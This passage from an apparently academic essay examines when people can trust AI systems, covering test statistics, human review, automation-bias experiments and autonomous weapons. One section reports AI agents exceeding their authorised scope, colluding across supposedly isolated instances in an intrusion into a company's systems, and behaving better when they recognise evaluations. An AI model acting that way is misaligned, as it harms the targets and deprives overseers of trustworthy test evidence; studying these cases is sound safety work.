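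Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point out that reliability can also lapse over time. They imagine a program that correctly treats patients from one postal district as more likely to have a serious cancer, because a factory there releases toxic waste. If the factory later shuts down and the extra risk disappears, the program may start to overdiagnose people from the district, and doctors may remove tumours that would never have harmed them. This mistake is hard to detect, because a patient who didn't need the operation looks like one whom it cured. Véliz and colleagues think only randomised trials would reveal it.

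### The demand for an explanation

Many people think we shouldn't trust a program unless somebody can explain its results. According to *Ethics of AI in Radiology*, the statistician David Spiegelhalter thinks developers should ask whether they could explain how a system works in general and how it "reached its conclusion in their particular case". *The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research* explains why this is difficult: an engineer can read the code of a modern AI system but can't interpret the thousands of numerical weights and billions of calculations behind its answers. So if trust requires an explanation, nobody should trust such a system, however well it has performed.

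Software can provide explanations of a sort. A program called LIME approximates another program's behaviour near a particular case with a simpler model that people can read. If the first program predicts that a patient has flu, LIME might show that sneezing and a headache counted towards the prediction and that the absence of fatigue counted against it.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that using a second program to explain an opaque one only moves the problem. Suppose a doctor uses one program to assess a mole and a second to explain the result, and the second lists the mole's size, shape and colour as the factors used. She now has to trust the second program, although she can't follow its workings either and it may leave out a factor that mattered. If she needs a third program to explain the second, she will need a fourth to explain the third,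 and so on without end.

This argument shows that an explanation doesn't justify trust by itself, but it doesn't show that explanations are useless. A doctor can test one without understanding the software that produced it. If LIME indicated that a skin program was responding to surgical ink, she could wash off the ink, photograph the mole again and see whether the score changed. She would then have the kind of reason for believing the explanation that reliabilists accept. The argument also has little force against programs simple enough to read, such as a short list of rules. Durán and Jongsma report that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin wants to exclude opaque programs from sensitive fields such as medicine, and someone who agrees with her can avoid the regress by using only readable programs.

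A better objection is that explaining how a system works doesn't show that it is accurate. *Trust in AI* (2022) argues that being able to interpret a model is neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting it. A doctor may understand a short list of rules perfectly and still not know whether following it saves lives. Jacovi and colleagues say that an explanation supports trust only if a person grasps the system's real reasoning and that reasoning matches her idea of good reasoning. A patient who doesn't know how to diagnose melanoma can't make that comparison. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* reports that, in practice, explanations may raise doctors' trust, lower it or leave it unchanged.

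Explanations are most valuable when test results are misleading. A skin program that had learned from surgical ink could pass any number of tests on photographs of moles that doctors had already marked. An explanation could reveal the fault before anyone used the program on an unmarked mole. An explanation is therefore one more reason to judge a system reliable, but a system can be trustworthy without one. Durán and Jongsma seem to waver on this point. Véliz and colleagues quote them calling transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that an opaque program is reliable.

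Patients may need explanations for other reasons too. Véliz and colleagues imagine a program that recommends a course of chemotherapy. Its recommendation may depend on how it weighs a longer life against more pain, and a patient who can't find this out can't decide whether she agrees. Durán and Jongsma accept that a doctor may be justified in believing a diagnosis without being justified in acting on it. In a passage that Ganapini (2021) quotes in her summary of their paper, they say people should not blindly follow even a reliable system's recommendations.

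### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a developer tests a program n times and it never fails. Its true failure rate p may still be above zero, because a program that fails rarely will often pass a short test. If the trials are independent, the chance that it passes all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with a test with no failures, statisticians often set this chance at 5 per cent and solve for p, which gives a value close to 3/n.

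Three hundred trials without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, and 3,000 support the claim that it is below 0.1 per cent. If the true rate were 0.1 per cent, a program would have slightly less than a 5 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 trials without failing. This doesn't mean that there is a 95 per cent chance that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, which would also depend on what we had reason to believe before the tests. A single failure in 3,000 trials would raise the bound to about 0.16 per cent.

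To support a claim that a system's failure rate is below one in a million, a developer would need three million trials without a failure. At one trial a minute, these would take more than five years.

The trials also have to be independent. A developer who tests a skin program on ten photographs of each of 300 moles gets 3,000 results, but a program that gets one photograph of a mole right will probably get the other nine right too. The 3,000 results may be little better as evidence than 300 independent trials, which support only the claim that the error rate is below 1 per cent.

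Most importantly, the test cases must resemble the cases in which people will use the system. Suppose all 3,000 test photographs came from clinics, but one photograph in ten in actual use will come from a patient's phone. The tests support a failure rate below 0.1 per cent in clinics but provide no evidence about phones. If the program failed on every phone photograph, its overall failure rate would be just over 10 per cent, and the test results would be the same. We would expect it to do better than that, but only because of what we know about cameras and skin. Resemblance is especially hard to achieve for weapons, because testers cannot create realistic wartime conditions in advance.

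Jacovi and colleagues add two conditions. First, the labels on the test cases must be correct. If the doctors who labeled the cases missed some melanomas, a program that agrees with them hasn't been shown to find melanomas. Second, the measure of success must match the contract. Researchers have several definitions of fairness, and no program can satisfy them all at once, so a program that passes one test of fairness may fail another.

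These conditions clarify what reliabilists should mean by a reliable program. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) reads computational reliabilism as a theory about how often a method has succeeded, but Durán prefers to think of reliability as a propensity, meaning how the program would perform over an appropriate range of cases. His view seems right, because a record of past success is evidence of the propensity and is only as good as the match between past and future cases.

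### When to keep a human check

*Trust in AI* recommends combining an estimate of how likely a model is to keep its contract with an analysis of the risks, to decide how far people should be involved in its decisions. A simple rule illustrates how this might work. Keep a human check if

(error rate alone − error rate with the check) × loss from an error > cost of checking.

The left side is the average loss that the check prevents per case. Suppose a program makes a mistake in 2 per cent of cases, a careful checker would reduce this to 1.5 per cent, each mistake costs 1,000 and each check costs 2. The check prevents an average loss of 0.005 × 1,000 = 5 per case, which is more than it costs, so the hospital should keep the check.

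Now suppose that the checker usually defers to the program, as people in experiments on automated advice often do. She changes so few of its answers that the error rate falls only to 1.9 per cent. Her check prevents a loss of 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 but still costs 2. The hospital should then drop the check or, better, make it more effective. With these costs, a check is worth keeping only if it reduces the error rate by more than 0.2 percentage points.

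Under the rule, a checker who would make more mistakes than the program if she worked alone may still be worth employing, provided she catches enough of the program's mistakes without adding many of her own. An excellent program may also need a check if its rare mistakes are very costly. Even the deferential checker would be worth her cost if each mistake cost more than 2,000.

Missing a melanoma is usually worse than removing a harmless mole, so a hospital would have to count these mistakes separately. Somebody also has to test the program and the doctor working together, because their combined error rate can't be worked out from the accuracy of each. The rule also leaves out some benefits of a check, such as having a person who can answer for the result. A hospital that stops checking altogether will stop learning how often the program is wrong, so checking a random sample might be worthwhile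 even when checking every case isn't worth the money.

### Why AI agents have weaker track records

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task in many steps and uses tools such as a web browser or a command line. Agents can quickly build up very large records, but these records are weaker evidence than the same number of trials of a skin program that never changed.

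One reason is that developers keep replacing the models. Véliz and colleagues made a similar point by contrasting opaque programs with aspirin, which doctors used long before anyone understood it. Aspirin works the same way every year, whereas many programs change as they receive new information. A new AI model may differ greatly from the last, so a good record for one model can be a poor guide to its successor. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether OpenAI's models would go beyond their instructions and attack outside targets through the software supply chain. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks were simulated, and the institute had switched off safeguards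 that would normally block dangerous requests, so these figures don't show how often customers would see such behaviour.

Another reason is that people use agents in settings that nobody tested. A skin program receives a photograph and returns a score, but an agent may read a web page that didn't exist when it was tested, or interact with other agents. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Agents that share plans are not independent trials, so the 3/n bound would not have applied to them either, even if all 1,200 had behaved well.

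The most troubling reason to doubt test results is that models sometimes recognise tests. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Shown one of each, the best model would have rated the test as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the human comparison group. There is also evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic reported in its *System Card: Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) that the model had recognised many of the company's tests and generally behaved unusually well after doing so.

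Researchers from OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research found evidence that models behave better because they recognise that they are being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from its users. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that models acted covertly less often when they were aware of this and more often when they were not. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model recognising tests better rather than behaving better.

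Suppose that an agent recognises nine tests in ten and never misbehaves when it does. Out of 3,000 clean trials, only the 300 that it didn't recognise are evidence of how it behaves when it thinks its actions have real effects. Those 300 support a failure rate below 1 per cent, not below 0.1 per cent. If it recognised every test, the trials would provide no such evidence. Developers can't solve this by discarding the tests that an agent recognised, because it may recognise a test without mentioning it.

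Even if models behave better when they recognise a test, a bad result is still useful evidence, because a model that misbehaves in a test will probably behave no better in use. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal safety tests. The model had not reliably stayed within the scope of what it was authorised to do. Staying within that scope is a contract in Jacovi and colleagues' sense, and OpenAI had direct evidence that the model couldn't be relied on to keep it. The record of the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which had begun to reach customers only in September, could not make up for this. OpenAI would have learned less from a pass, because the model might merely have recognised the tests.

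## Whether a human check adds anything

When tests cannot show how a system will behave, the usual safeguard is to have a person review its results. How well this works also matters to the dispute about trust. Ryan and Hatherley think a patient should trust the doctor who uses a diagnostic program, not the program. But if the doctor accepts whatever the program produces, a patient who trusts him is still depending on the program. Ryan could then tell her to trust the people who built and tested it, but he could not say that her doctor's judgement protects her from its mistakes.

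Experiments have found two opposite tendencies in how people respond to machines. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It can lead people to act on bad advice, or to fail to act because no alarm has sounded. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement, despite evidence that the machine is better.

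### Random advice about whom to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how far people would follow a robot whose advice was worthless. In the first experiment, 135 undergraduates each took charge of a simulated drone that flew itself to 12 destinations. At each destination, participants saw eight aerial photographs for about two-thirds of a second each, half marked with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had. They rated their confidence, heard the robot's advice, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile.

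To get participants to take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. They told them that sparing enemies would also lead to civilian deaths, so never firing was not a safe choice. The robot said that it could analyse such images but might be wrong, and that the decision was the participant's. It actually analysed nothing, and disagreed with the participant in half the trials regardless of whether the participant was right.

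Participants' first answers were right 72.1 per cent of the time. When the robot agreed with them, they almost never changed their minds. When it disagreed, they reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases, and in 61.9 per cent their decision about firing went against their first identification. Their accuracy in these trials fell to 53.8 per cent, close to chance. The robot disagreed in only half the trials, so the loss over the whole task was about half as large. Whether the robot was in the room or projected on a screen made no difference. People deferred to it more if they thought it more intelligent or were less sure of themselves. Those who kept their first answer had been 66 per cent confident in it on average, compared with 49 per cent for those who changed it.

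In the second experiment, 423 American adults did the same task online with one of three robots. One looked and talked like a person, one was a box with cameras that talked the same way, and one was the same box but gave its advice as text. Participants reversed their identification in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with the first robot, 68.9 per cent with the second and 65.1 per cent with the third, so a humanlike manner made only a small difference. Across all three robots, participants changed their decision about firing in 66.7 per cent of disagreements, and their accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent, which is worse than guessing. This can happen because people's first answers were usually right, so a robot that contradicted them at random was usually wrong. Yet participants rated the robot's ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85.

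Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not model how armed forces identify targets, and that future studies should include people with military, police or emergency medical experience. Nobody told the participants whether their answers were right, so they could not discover that the robot was useless. They also could not check its advice against the symbol, which had gone. Someone who is 49 per cent confident has some reason to change her answer when a machine apparently built for the job contradicts it. She trusted the robot too much, since it deserved no trust, but she need not have been careless.

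The experiments also didn't include a human adviser, so they can't show whether people defer to machines in particular or to any partner who sounds competent. They do show that having the final say is not enough, since the participants had it, mostly took it seriously, and did worse than if they had ignored the robot.

### Friendly and enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, compared macheine advisers with human ones. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's shape whether it was friendly or hostile, with some of its features partly or wholly hidden. They then received a suggestion from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained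 or as still in testing and training, and randomly varied whether the suggestion was right.

People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. This figure isn't directly comparable with the much higher ones from the drone experiments, because it includes rounds in which the adviser agreed. Random advice contradicts people about half the time, so if few people switched after the adviser had agreed with them, they gave way in roughly 46 per cent of disagreements.

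A well-tested human analyst influenced people most. But when the adviser was still in training, people followed the algorithm more often than the analyst, perhaps because they expected even an unfinished program to do better than a novice.

Horowitz and Kahn also scored people on their knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. With other characteristics held constant, people with the lowest scores had a 20 per cent chance of switching after an algorithm's advice. The chance was 25 per cent for people with a modest background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. They interpret the results to mean that beginners are wary of AI, people who know a little rely on it too much, and people who know a lot rely on it about as much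 as they should.

The curve doesn't establish this by itself, because switching is not the same as automation bias. Someone who corrects a mistake after good advice has used the advice well, and someone who never switches may just be stubborn. Another result is better evidence for this reading. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rather than creating one rose with their background in AI, from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent. But most participants had little judgement of their own to set against the advice. In the practice rounds, without time pressure, they got an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five right, and guessing would have averaged 2.5.

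### Cadets and soldiers

For years there was little comparable research on soldiers. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) reported that few American military research programmes on autonomy or AI studied trust directly. The programmes concentrated on features such as transparency and reliability that were supposed to build trust into the system. Two studies from 2026 tested military personnel, and both found less deference than the drone experiments suggest.

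Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The cadets changed their answers much less often (the paper gives two sets of figures, 6.5 against 11.6 per cent and 14 against 23 per cent). They also seemed to pay more attention to the evidence for the advice. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, while the description made almost no difference to the civilians.

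In the easier rounds, where people could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice, civilians followed an algorithm's wrong advice 9 per cent of the time. Cadets were less than half as likely to make this mistake, according to Defense One (2026). The 9 per cent seems to be a share of all the easier rounds with an algorithm's advice, including those where the advice was right. If so, when the algorithm wrongly contradicted civilians, they followed it more than 9 per cent of the time.

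Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training in AI and in high-stakes decisions probably helped, but say they can't prove it. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were much better at recognising aircraft, getting 77 per cent right in practice against the civilians' 52 per cent. In the earlier survey, people who did well in practice were less easily swayed, and the comparison of switching rates doesn't adjust for this. The civilians also answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time many more people had used AI.

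The other study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), came closer to real targeting. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of an AI system that armed forces use to help choose targets. They tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system, especially when a strike would do a lot of collateral damage. Giving participants more detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

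This is the best evidence so far against the common assumption that soldiers will rubber-stamp whatever a targeting program suggests. But an officer could trust a program less than he trusts a colleague and still approve most of its bad suggestions. To tell whether his check adds anything, we would need to know how often he approves the wrong strikes and refuses the right ones. It also isn't clear that removing the difference in trust was an improvement, because the extra detail made people readier to accept the system's suggestions, which helps only if the suggestions are good.

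Checking may also be harder in war than in an experiment. Shereshevsky contrasts a human-led process that finds a hundred lawful targets in a year with an AI system that could produce fifty in a day. He worries that armies will destroy far more within the law, but the faster pace would also leave less time for checking. An officer who reviewed fifty targets in an eight-hour day would have less than ten minutes for each. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks (2026), software can also narrow a commander's options before he knows there was a choice to make. Even if he rejects a bad target on his screen, he can't consider a better option that the program left out.

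### Why people defer in one study and refuse in another

Disasters have happened both when crews rejected an automated system's output and when they accepted it. In 1988 the crew of the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the result. In 2003 Patriot missile crews shot down friendly aircraft after trusting an automated system that had misidentified them.

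Earlier laboratory research was also divided. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts, and seen its mistakes, were less willing to rely on it, even when it had done better than a human forecaster. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Professionals who regularly made forecasts gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

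These findings are compatible because the participants were in different positions. Dietvorst's had seen the algorithm fail, whereas Holbrook's had no way to tell when the robot was wrong. Holbrook's participants also had little confidence in their own memories, and people generally defer more when they are unsure of themselves. The advice itself matters too. In both drone experiments, participants were less willing to reverse an identification of civilians than one of enemies, so they resisted the robot more when its advice was to kill. The Israeli personnel were similarly most reluctant to follow the system when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage.

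The studies also made different comparisons. Holbrook and colleagues compared people's answers before and after a machine's advice, while the Israeli study compared a machine's advice with a person's. Someone who followed a machine most of the time, and a colleague even more often, would count as deferential in the first study and as averse to algorithms in the second.

A good checker overrules the machine mainly when it is wrong. To do this she needs what Lee and See call resolution, which means that her trust varies with how capable the machine actually is. A general tendency to trust or distrust machines isn't enough.

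### When a person and a machine do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports the differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

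People working with AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64), but on average they did slightly worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23). So a hospital can expect better decisions if it gives its doctors a good program, but if it already runs a good program, it can't assume that adding a doctor to check the program will improve them too.

People and AI together did better than either alone when people were the more accurate partner (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (g = −0.54). A person made the final decision in over 95 per cent of the systems, so people were evidently overruling the more accurate AI when it was right. Combinations also lost accuracy when people had to choose between fixed options (g = −0.27), as someone checking a diagnosis or a target does. They did better when people had to create something,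 such as a text or an image, but that gain could have been due to chance.

One of the experiments they discuss used the same design for several tasks. An AI program recognised fake hotel reviews with 73 per cent accuracy, compared with 55 per cent for people alone and 69 per cent for people who had the program's advice. On photographs of birds, the program also scored 73 per cent, but people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with its advice. Adding a person to the program therefore raised the error rate from 27 to 31 per cent for the reviews and cut it from 27 to 10 per cent for the birds. Under the checking rule in the last section, it wouldn't be worth adding people to check the hotel reviews even if they were unpaid. The results also show why a program and its checker must be tested together, as the third view of trust would suggest.

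Some simple arithmetic shows why a good machine is hard to improve on. Suppose that a program chooses between two answers and is wrong in a fraction e of cases. A checker overrules a fraction c of its wrong answers and a fraction s of its right ones. She removes e × c errors and adds (1 − e) × s new ones, so she makes the results more accurate only if

c / s > (1 − e) / e.

If a program is wrong in 27 per cent of cases, a human checker reduces the number of errors only if she is more than 2.7 times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. If the program is wrong in 2 per cent of cases, she must be more than 49 times as likely. A checker who caught half of the mistakes at that lower error rate would still add more errors than she removed if she overruled more than about 1 per cent of the correct answers.

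People also seem to become less vigilant as machines improve. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. So as a program improves, the person checking it needs to be more discerning but has less reason to pay attention.

Vaccaro and colleagues found very large differences between experiments, many of which they couldn't explain, so their averages are a poor guide to any particular hospital or army. The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023. If newer models outperform people at more of these tasks, giving a person the final say will probably make decisions less accurate in more cases, but these experiments can't confirm that.

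### What might make a check work

Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis found that neither a program's explanations nor statements of its confidence made a significant difference, though designers often hope that explanations will help people notice mistakes. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think there was no difference because participants had no chance to learn. They re-examined the 74 papers from that analysis and found that a typical study consisted of one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers had any condition with such feedback.

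When participants had explanations but no feedback, the person and program together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When participants had both explanations and feedback, the combination tended to do better (g = 0.30), though the range of uncertainty included zero. An explanation is plausibly more useful to someone who has learned what the program's mistakes look like. But the comparison is between different studies, none of which varied only the feedback, so Berger and colleagues ask for experiments that do.

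Even if feedback works, weapons operators may not get much of it. A doctor often learns eventually whether a mole was cancerous, but an officer who approves a strike may never find out who was in the building. Holbrook and colleagues point out that records of strikes can be biased, as when an army assumes the people it killed were combatants unless someone proves otherwise. An officer who learned from such records would grow more confident in the program's mistakes.

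A checker can also examine evidence about the case herself. Hanhart and Zohar describe research by Sarah Lebovitz and colleagues, who watched radiologists use AI tools in three departments of a teaching hospital. In one department, radiologists who disagreed with the program investigated why. They were reading chest scans, so they could look at neighbouring slices, change the contrast and compare earlier images. In the other two, radiologists accepted the program's output without scrutiny or dismissed it without considering it. There was little to investigate in a single X-ray of a hand. This was an observational study of one hospital, but its findings are consistent with the drone experiments, in which people had no evidence they could re-examine.

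Another remedy is to make people think before they see the machine's answer, or to show the answer only if they ask for it. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overtrust in an AI that helped people plan healthy meals, and suggest trying them in life-or-death decisions. However, their own participants gave an answer, with no time limit, before the robot spoke, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed. Committing to an answer first probably doesn't help much if the person can't look at the evidence again.

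The evidence for training is mixed. The cadets' results are encouraging but don't show that training caused them. Hanhart and Zohar report that, in a decade of research in medicine, general lessons in critical thinking or cognitive biases haven't reliably improved diagnosis. Doctors do benefit from going through the features of a particular case and asking which support the leading diagnosis and which count against it. This suggests teaching operators where a particular system tends to fail, rather than warning them about automation bias in general.

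Finally, one could divide the task so that the person and the system each do the part they do better, rather than asking the person to check everything. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that divided the work in advance. The average effect in those experiments was positive (g = 0.22) but not statistically significant.

No strong evidence shows that any of these remedies works for decisions about killing. An army could at least measure how well its operators check the machine's recommendations. During training, it could mix recommendations it knows are wrong with others it knows are right, and measure the share of each that an operator rejects. These shares are the rates c and s, which determine whether she improves on the machine. Telling her afterwards which recommendations were wrong would also give her feedback that she might never get in combat.

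## Whether soldiers and civilians can trust an autonomous weapon

An officer can reject a bad recommendation from a program, but once she has launched an autonomous weapon, it attacks targets without further approval from her. She and the soldiers around her therefore have to decide beforehand whether to trust it. American defence advisers identified this as a major concern as early as 2012, according to Mezzacappa and colleagues (2025). The people who live where the weapon operates face the same question, but nobody consults them before the launch.

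### Why more autonomy might mean less trust

In *Trust but Verify*, Heather Roff and David Danks (2018) argue that soldiers currently have no way to trust an autonomous weapon as deeply as its proper use requires. The slides for their talk *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System* set out the steps of their argument. The weapon they have in mind is more capable than the Phalanx gun. It detects and responds to changes in its circumstances, and it makes plans that go beyond its immediate goal. If its task were to cut off a town's supplies, for example, it might let a lone truck pass to find the depot. Roff and Danks thought such weapons would probably exist in the near future.

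They begin with ordinary equipment, for which soldiers need only predictability-based trust. A soldier trusts her rifle if it fires when she pulls the trigger and rarely jams. If it does jam, the cause is mechanical, and she doesn't have to consider intentions. She can trust it only in conditions similar to those in which she already knows how it behaves.

Soldiers need more from one another, because in battle they face situations that no exercise covered. Suppose a sergeant leaves a private to guard a bridge, and a crowd of refugees arrives with a few armed men among them. She never told him what to do about this, but she can judge whether he will fire if she knows what he cares about and how he behaves when frightened. Roff and Danks call this interpersonal trust, and it rests on knowing why someone acts as well as what he usually does.

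Soldiers can't predict an autonomous weapon as they predict a rifle, because it adapts and may do something new even in familiar conditions. They can't understand it as they understand a comrade either, because it has no human beliefs or desires, and the ideas people use to explain one another may not apply to it, especially if it learns. Armed forces could perhaps teach soldiers another way to understand it, but the way they now buy, train with and deploy weapons doesn't do this. Roff and Danks conclude that, at least for weapons of the near future, more autonomy will paradoxically bring less trust.

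Roff and Danks's interpersonal trust requires less than Ryan's accounts of trust do. The sergeant doesn't have to think that the private feels goodwill towards her or would wrong her by failing. But this trust must require more than understanding. An experienced officer may understand an enemy commander's values well enough to predict what he will do in situations neither has met before, and still not trust him. Roff and Danks also require that the trusted party be "sensible", which presumably rules out the enemy commander, since from his point of view it is sensible to kill her.

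### Predicting the result but not the route

In Increment's interview *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks gives the example of someone who orders a robot to clear a room of hostile forces. She doesn't know in advance how it will move through the room, and she may not know whom it will consider hostile. Only the second should worry her much. A passenger can trust a taxi driver to get to the station without knowing which streets he will take, but not if the driver might decide that some other building is the station. Danks seems to agree, since he says that what matters is predictability with regard to what the user intended.

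Autonomy can make the result easier to predict. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, imagines an arrow with stabilisers that correct its course when the wind blows it aside. Nobody controls the arrow after the archer lets go, but it does what she intended more dependably than an ordinary arrow would. Devitt also imagines a projectile that could abort its mission if a child entered the target building. An officer who fired it would be less sure of destroying the building but more sure of not killing a child. If it worked, she would have reason to trust it more than a projectile that could not abort, and Roff and Danks's paradox would not hold.

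The projectile might not work in practice. Wind pushes the arrow in the same way over any battlefield, but the projectile has to recognise children in smoke, in the dark, or in an adult's arms. Danks says that AI researchers are good at building systems that work reliably in particular contexts, but that these systems are not necessarily good at identifying their context or noticing that it has changed. Enemies will also try to deceive them. Danks mentions that a few pieces of tape on a stop sign can make many self-driving cars' perceptual systems read it as a speed limit sign. An enemy who learned that a weapon aborted its attacks near children could put child-sized dummies in the windows of his headquarters.

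Weapons that have to interpret varied scenes therefore seem unpredictable, but not all weapons that choose their own targets do. The Phalanx chooses among fast objects approaching a ship, and its crew can know fairly well what it will do. Commanders can make a more adaptable weapon more predictable by limiting the area it searches, the time it has and the kinds of target it may attack. Danks wants a person to look at the weapon and its surroundings before each mission and decide whether it should start. He prefers this to an off switch, which the enemy would try to use. But some weapons loiter in the air for long periods, and a road that was full of tanks when the officer approved the mission may be full of refugees by the time the weapon attacks.

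Trust in a weapon also depends on what it does predictably. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, points out that a weapon could find and hit enemy vehicles very reliably while taking no account of the civilians beside them. He uses research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that people asking whether they can trust someone may be asking whether that person is capable, reliable, sincere or ethical. Wood thinks an opaque weapon could earn trust on every count except sincerity. If it always succeeded in tests, people could call it capable and reliable, and if it always held back when a target was unclear or civilians were at risk, they could call it ethical in a loose sense. These judgments depend on what the weapon does rather than why, so predictability-based trust could supply much of what Roff and Danks want from interpersonal trust, provided the tests resembled the war.

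### Trusting the officer who sends it

Most soldiers who depend on a weapon never operate it. An infantryman can know nothing about the artillery behind him and still trust it, because he trusts the gunners not to drop shells on him. He could similarly trust an autonomous weapon because he trusts the officer who decides when to launch it. Danks says that in modern Western forces the person who deploys such a weapon will be responsible if it goes wrong, so armed forces have a strong reason not to use one they don't trust. Ryan would accept this, since the infantryman is trusting the officer.

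It helps the infantryman only if the officer has good reasons for her own confidence. Christina Balis and Paul O'Neill think those reasons needn't concern the machine's motives. In a 2022 paper, also called *Trust in AI*, for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, they say that positive expectations about an artificial agent's behaviour may be enough for trust. They mainly discuss AI that helps commanders make decisions, but their definition of trust would cover weapons too.

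Roff and Danks could accept this definition and ask what the officer's expectations are based on when the situation is new. Danks says it is very hard to know whether a system will do the right thing in surprising circumstances without knowing its priorities and which actions it can take. This seems right, but knowing a weapon's priorities involves much less than knowing a comrade's character. An officer might know that a weapon will abandon any target within 200 metres of an ambulance, and rely on this in a village she has never seen, without thinking that the weapon cares about the wounded. She needs to understand something about why the weapon acts as it does, but "interpersonal" is a misleading name for trust based on that understanding.

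Balis and O'Neill add that people who trust an AI system are often trusting its provider too, and that trust in the surrounding organisation is the hardest part to achieve. An officer who knows the weapon's priorities probably learned them from the manufacturer. If the manufacturer has overstated how well the weapon recognises ambulances, her confidence is misplaced, however carefully she decides when to launch.

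McFarland observes in *Reconciling Trust and Control* that people who talk about trusting AI accept some uncertainty about what it will do, whereas legal discussions are mostly about whether responsible operators can reliably guide it. A soldier has better reason to trust an officer who can guide the weapon than one who only hopes it will work as intended.

Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed nearly 100 senior officers in October 2023 and describes the results in the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*. The officers each read nine descriptions of an imaginary AI-enhanced technology in a war with a major power, and rated how much they would trust working with it. The descriptions varied in how the technology was used, its results and the rules governing it. The officers trusted it more when it didn't kill, when a person supervised it and when it rarely misidentified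 targets. They also trusted it more when it spared civilians, protected their own forces, helped the mission and complied with international law. Their trust fell sharply when it carried out lethal strikes by itself.

These officers are not representative of the American forces, as Lushenko says, and the war was hypothetical. The survey also can't show whether officers need interpersonal trust, because Lushenko defined trust as the belief that a technology will perform as expected. But one officer wanted accuracy above 95 per cent for strike systems "without a human to hold accountable", which suggests that the officer thought precision could partly make up for the missing person. Lushenko later gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets training to be officers at American universities. They were more trusting than the officers, and more willing to work with a system that misidentified targets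 if it did the most for the mission.

### Handlers, shared training and new ways of buying weapons

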